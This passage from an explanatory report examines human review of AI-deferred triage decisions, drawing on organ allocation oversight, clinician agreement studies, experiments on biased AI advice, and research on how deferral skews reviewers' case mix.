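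Much less is known about other organs, although the practice is common there too. Across all organs, staff skipped patients for 19 percent of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, about six times the rate of a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* that recent practice for livers had not been well described. The kidney results may not apply to other organs. Surgeons use fewer than a fifth of available donor lungs, so getting them to willing hospitals faster could save many more. Being skipped is also more dangerous for patients who need a liver, because no machine can replace a failed liver's function as dialysis does for kidneys.

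### After the 2025 directive

On 21 February 2025, HRSA (2025) sent OPTN a directive that described "potentially widespread non-compliance" with the allocation rules. Much of it is about how decisions are explained and recorded. Staff enter a code to explain why they skipped a patient, and HRSA demanded a plan to audit the use of the code "other, specify". It also wanted better codes for hospitals' refusals, since OPTN had updated those codes only twice in 25 years. Some staff had been offering organs by personal phone and text message, where neither OPTN nor HRSA could check what they said. A hospital that used the wastage exception had to justify it for the particular organ, rather than cite a general wish to avoid waste.

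Yu and colleagues' data show why HRSA cared about the codes. In 2020, most refusals that hospitals recorded before a switch concerned the donor's medical history. By 2024 the largest category was "other", from which an investigator can learn almost nothing about whether staff were right to abandon the list.

OPTN's plan went beyond the directive by proposing criteria for when staff may depart from the list, perhaps based on how far down the list the organ has been offered or how many hours it has been in storage. Such a criterion would act as a trigger, because staff could leave the list only once the organ met it. OPTN expected this work to take 19 to 36 months. By January 2026 a working group had drafted a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, and HRSA had created compliance reports for every procurement organisation, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). In August 2025 HHS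 had opened a public website that tracks departures by organisation.

A study by He and colleagues found that the share of kidney transplants that departed from the list's order fell from 20.2 percent in the year to October 2024 to 16.8 percent in the following year. The share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7 to 72.0 percent over the same period, which counts against the prediction that stricter adherence to the list would waste organs.

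It doesn't prove them wrong. Organisations recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys in the second year, and the number transplanted fell by about 150. They may have stopped recovering some of the kidneys that were hardest to place, which would raise the share in use without helping any patient. OPTN also changed its kidney quality score at the start of the second year, and He and colleagues do not try to separate the effects. It is encouraging that departures fell only for kidneys with better scores and stayed at about 30 percent among the poorest kidneys, where the case for rescue is strongest.

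None of this tests deferral directly, because staff chose the cases themselves and no program stopped to ask them for a decision. Many of them also worked for organisations whose official ratings depended on the result. A reviewer who receives the case of Carla and David from a hospital's system can't choose which cases reach her and has no such stake in the answer. The organ figures are more worrying for people who want software to advise and staff to make every decision, because staff who could set aside a carefully negotiated ranking of patients whenever they liked did so more and more often.

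### Whether the answer depends on who is asked

Deferring to a person is hard to defend if one reviewer would give Carla the bed and another would not. João Gabriel Rosa Ramos and colleagues measured how often doctors agree in *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions for intensive care unit admission* (2016). Nine senior doctors read 40 descriptions of real patients and gave each a priority for intensive care, on a scale with four main levels. When they used their own judgement, they typically agreed on about half of the cases. When they answered an algorithm's questions and let it calculate the priority, they agreed on about 64 percent.

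The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure that is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Agreement improved, but not dramatically, because the doctors still had to judge each patient to answer the questions. The algorithm made them more consistent only in how they combined their answers.

The result limits what one reviewer can offer, even though consistency isn't the same as being right. If two competent doctors often disagree about ordinary priorities, they are unlikely to agree more often on cases a system hands over because two principles conflict.

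The before-and-after figures in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* can't show whether nurses were right when they overruled the software. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients on whom the nurse and the software disagreed. Even then, a patient whom the nurse moved up would be treated sooner, which might prevent the crisis that would have shown the nurse was right.

### Whether reviewers correct discriminatory advice

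In experiments with invented cases, researchers know which advice is biased. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Hammaad Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of crisis-line calls, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, the man's race and religion made no difference to their choices. When a biased program recommended the police more often for Black and Muslim men, both groups followed it, and the clinicians resisted it no better than the others.

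The same biased program did no detectable harm when it only flagged a risk of violence and left participants to decide how to respond. So the wording of the advice mattered more than medical training did. A triage system that displays "give the bed to David" may influence a reviewer more than one that shows the two predictions and the disputed frailty grade.

Showing reviewers the reasons for a prediction may not be enough to protect patients from a bad one. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians got 73 percent right. A deliberately biased model, such as one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among participants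 who also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, even though those parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from a program. The participants were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Fair advice made their choices less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A hospital reviewer has different loyalties but may face similar pressure if managers want beds to turn over quickly.

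In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to supervise algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty program seem acceptable, and the person who failed to catch the fault takes the blame. The European rules on overseers in high-risk systems also depend on people being able to supervise algorithms. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before putting the algorithm into use.

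This demand is sensible for a hospital that wants to buy a new triage system, but it is harder to apply in an emergency, when the alternative to an untested reviewer may be an equally untested score. Green's argument is strongest against people who approve a program's advice one case after another. It applies less to a reviewer who sees only the cases where a limit changes the result, because that reviewer at least knows what is in dispute.

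### How the choice of cases affects the reviewer

Sending a reviewer only selected cases creates a problem. In the usual mathematics of deferral, the reviewer's error rate is fixed, whatever cases the system sends. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Too Much of the Same*.

The researchers first tested the automated systems. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two classes made up about 3 percent of the training images. Three deferral methods, each allowed to hand over about a tenth of new images, handed over between 38 and 48 percent of the rare class. The researchers then removed most of one class from the training data for other tasks. In the task using galaxy photographs, that class made up about 90 percent of the images handed over by two of the three methods.

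Deferral is partly meant to send people the rare cases, since the system has had few examples to learn from. The X-ray figures are also less extreme than they sound. If 1,000 new images contain 32 from the rare class, handing over 100 images would include only 12 to 15 of those, so the reviewer would still see mostly common cases. The reviewer's cases become badly skewed toward a group when it is scarce in the training data but not among the hospital's patients, as might happen if the hospital bought a system trained on patients elsewhere.

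Pesenti and colleagues then gave 226 members of the public 150 galaxy images each and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. Half the galaxies were smooth for one group, nine in ten for another, and one in ten for the third. Nobody told the participants the proportion or whether their answers were correct.

| Share of images that were smooth | Smooth galaxies identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 90% | 62% |
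| 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 79% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People did worst on smooth galaxies when these were most common, and worst on the other kind when that was most common. Participants with a lopsided set got about 65 percent right overall, compared with 75 percent for those with an even set, because most of their images were of the kind they were getting wrong.

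The most likely explanation is that people expected a roughly even mix of answers. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they doubted themselves and switched, and the longer the run, the more often the switch was a mistake. Students do something similar when the correct answer on a multiple-choice test is "C" five times in a row. Pesenti and colleagues present this explanation as exploratory, and it might not apply to trained staff who know what mix to expect.

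Research on airport security and breast cancer screening found the opposite problem, that staff tend to miss rare weapons or tumours because they have got used to seeing nothing. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger in triage. In the earlier example, only 9 percent of the sensitive trigger's stops were real conflicts. A reviewer who behaves like the airport staff will miss some of these, while one who behaves like the galaxy sorters will start to see conflicts that aren't there and may overturn good allocations.

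Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be lopsided, or training the system to allow for how people react, but neither has been tested yet. Adding randomly chosen ordinary cases, which a hospital might already do to check its trigger, could make the mix less lopsided but would lengthen the queue.

### When review is likely to help

The evidence is strongest that people decide handed-over cases better when they know something the system doesn't. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Patrick Hemmer and colleagues had people estimate house prices with advice from a program. When people could see a photograph of the house, which the program couldn't, they and the program together did better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, supports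 this with a larger analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with a program did worse than the better of the two working alone, but the combination tended to gain where people alone were better than the program and to lose where they were worse.

This condition is plausible for triage but remains a proposal. A nurse who can see that the woman with cerebral palsy is wide awake has information the software lacks, as with the photograph, but a triage officer working from the same laboratory values as the software does not. The transplant doctors also show that knowing more about patients doesn't guarantee better results. As models improve, the reviewer's advantage will probably be limited to facts that nobody has entered in the record.

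Experiments have also tested whether people should form their own view before they see the advice, with mixed results. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues studied wildlife photographs that a system had handed over to people. People were most accurate when they were told that the system had handed over the image but not what it had predicted. Pesenti and colleagues describe the effect of seeing the prediction as anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they are given.

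But *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, found a drawback to having people record a provisional opinion before they see a program's advice. Among nineteen veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who had to do this were less likely to agree with the program afterwards, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

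A triage hospital could have the reviewer first check the facts about both patients without knowing which one ranked first, since an independent check is most useful at this step. She could then see the predictions and the number of lives at stake, which she needs to weigh a conflict and can't estimate well herself. No one has tested this order in a triage experiment.

Psychologists have tested whether having to give reasons improves judgement, though not for the allocation of beds or organs. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess, and who will ask how they decided. If they learn this only afterwards, they mostly defend what they have already done.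 The organ codes met almost none of these conditions. Staff could choose "other", and in most cases nobody asked them to explain further. A reviewer who decides for Carla would need to write down the reasons before the bed is assigned, and a colleague who doesn't share the reviewer's views would need to read them.

Audits have the weakest evidence relative to how often people recommend them. Out-of-sequence transplants fell after officials began counting them, but too much else changed to attribute the fall to the audits. Counting departures from a ranking also shows only how often people overrule it. To learn whether they were right to, the organ network would have to track what happened to the skipped patients, as Gupta and colleagues did for some of them.

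A hospital can't settle a dispute about values by tracking what happens to patients, but before it relies on reviewers, it could cheaply test whether they decide consistently. It could send the same fifty past cases to several reviewers separately, change the patient's disability or race in some copies, and see how often the answers change with the reviewer or the patient's group.
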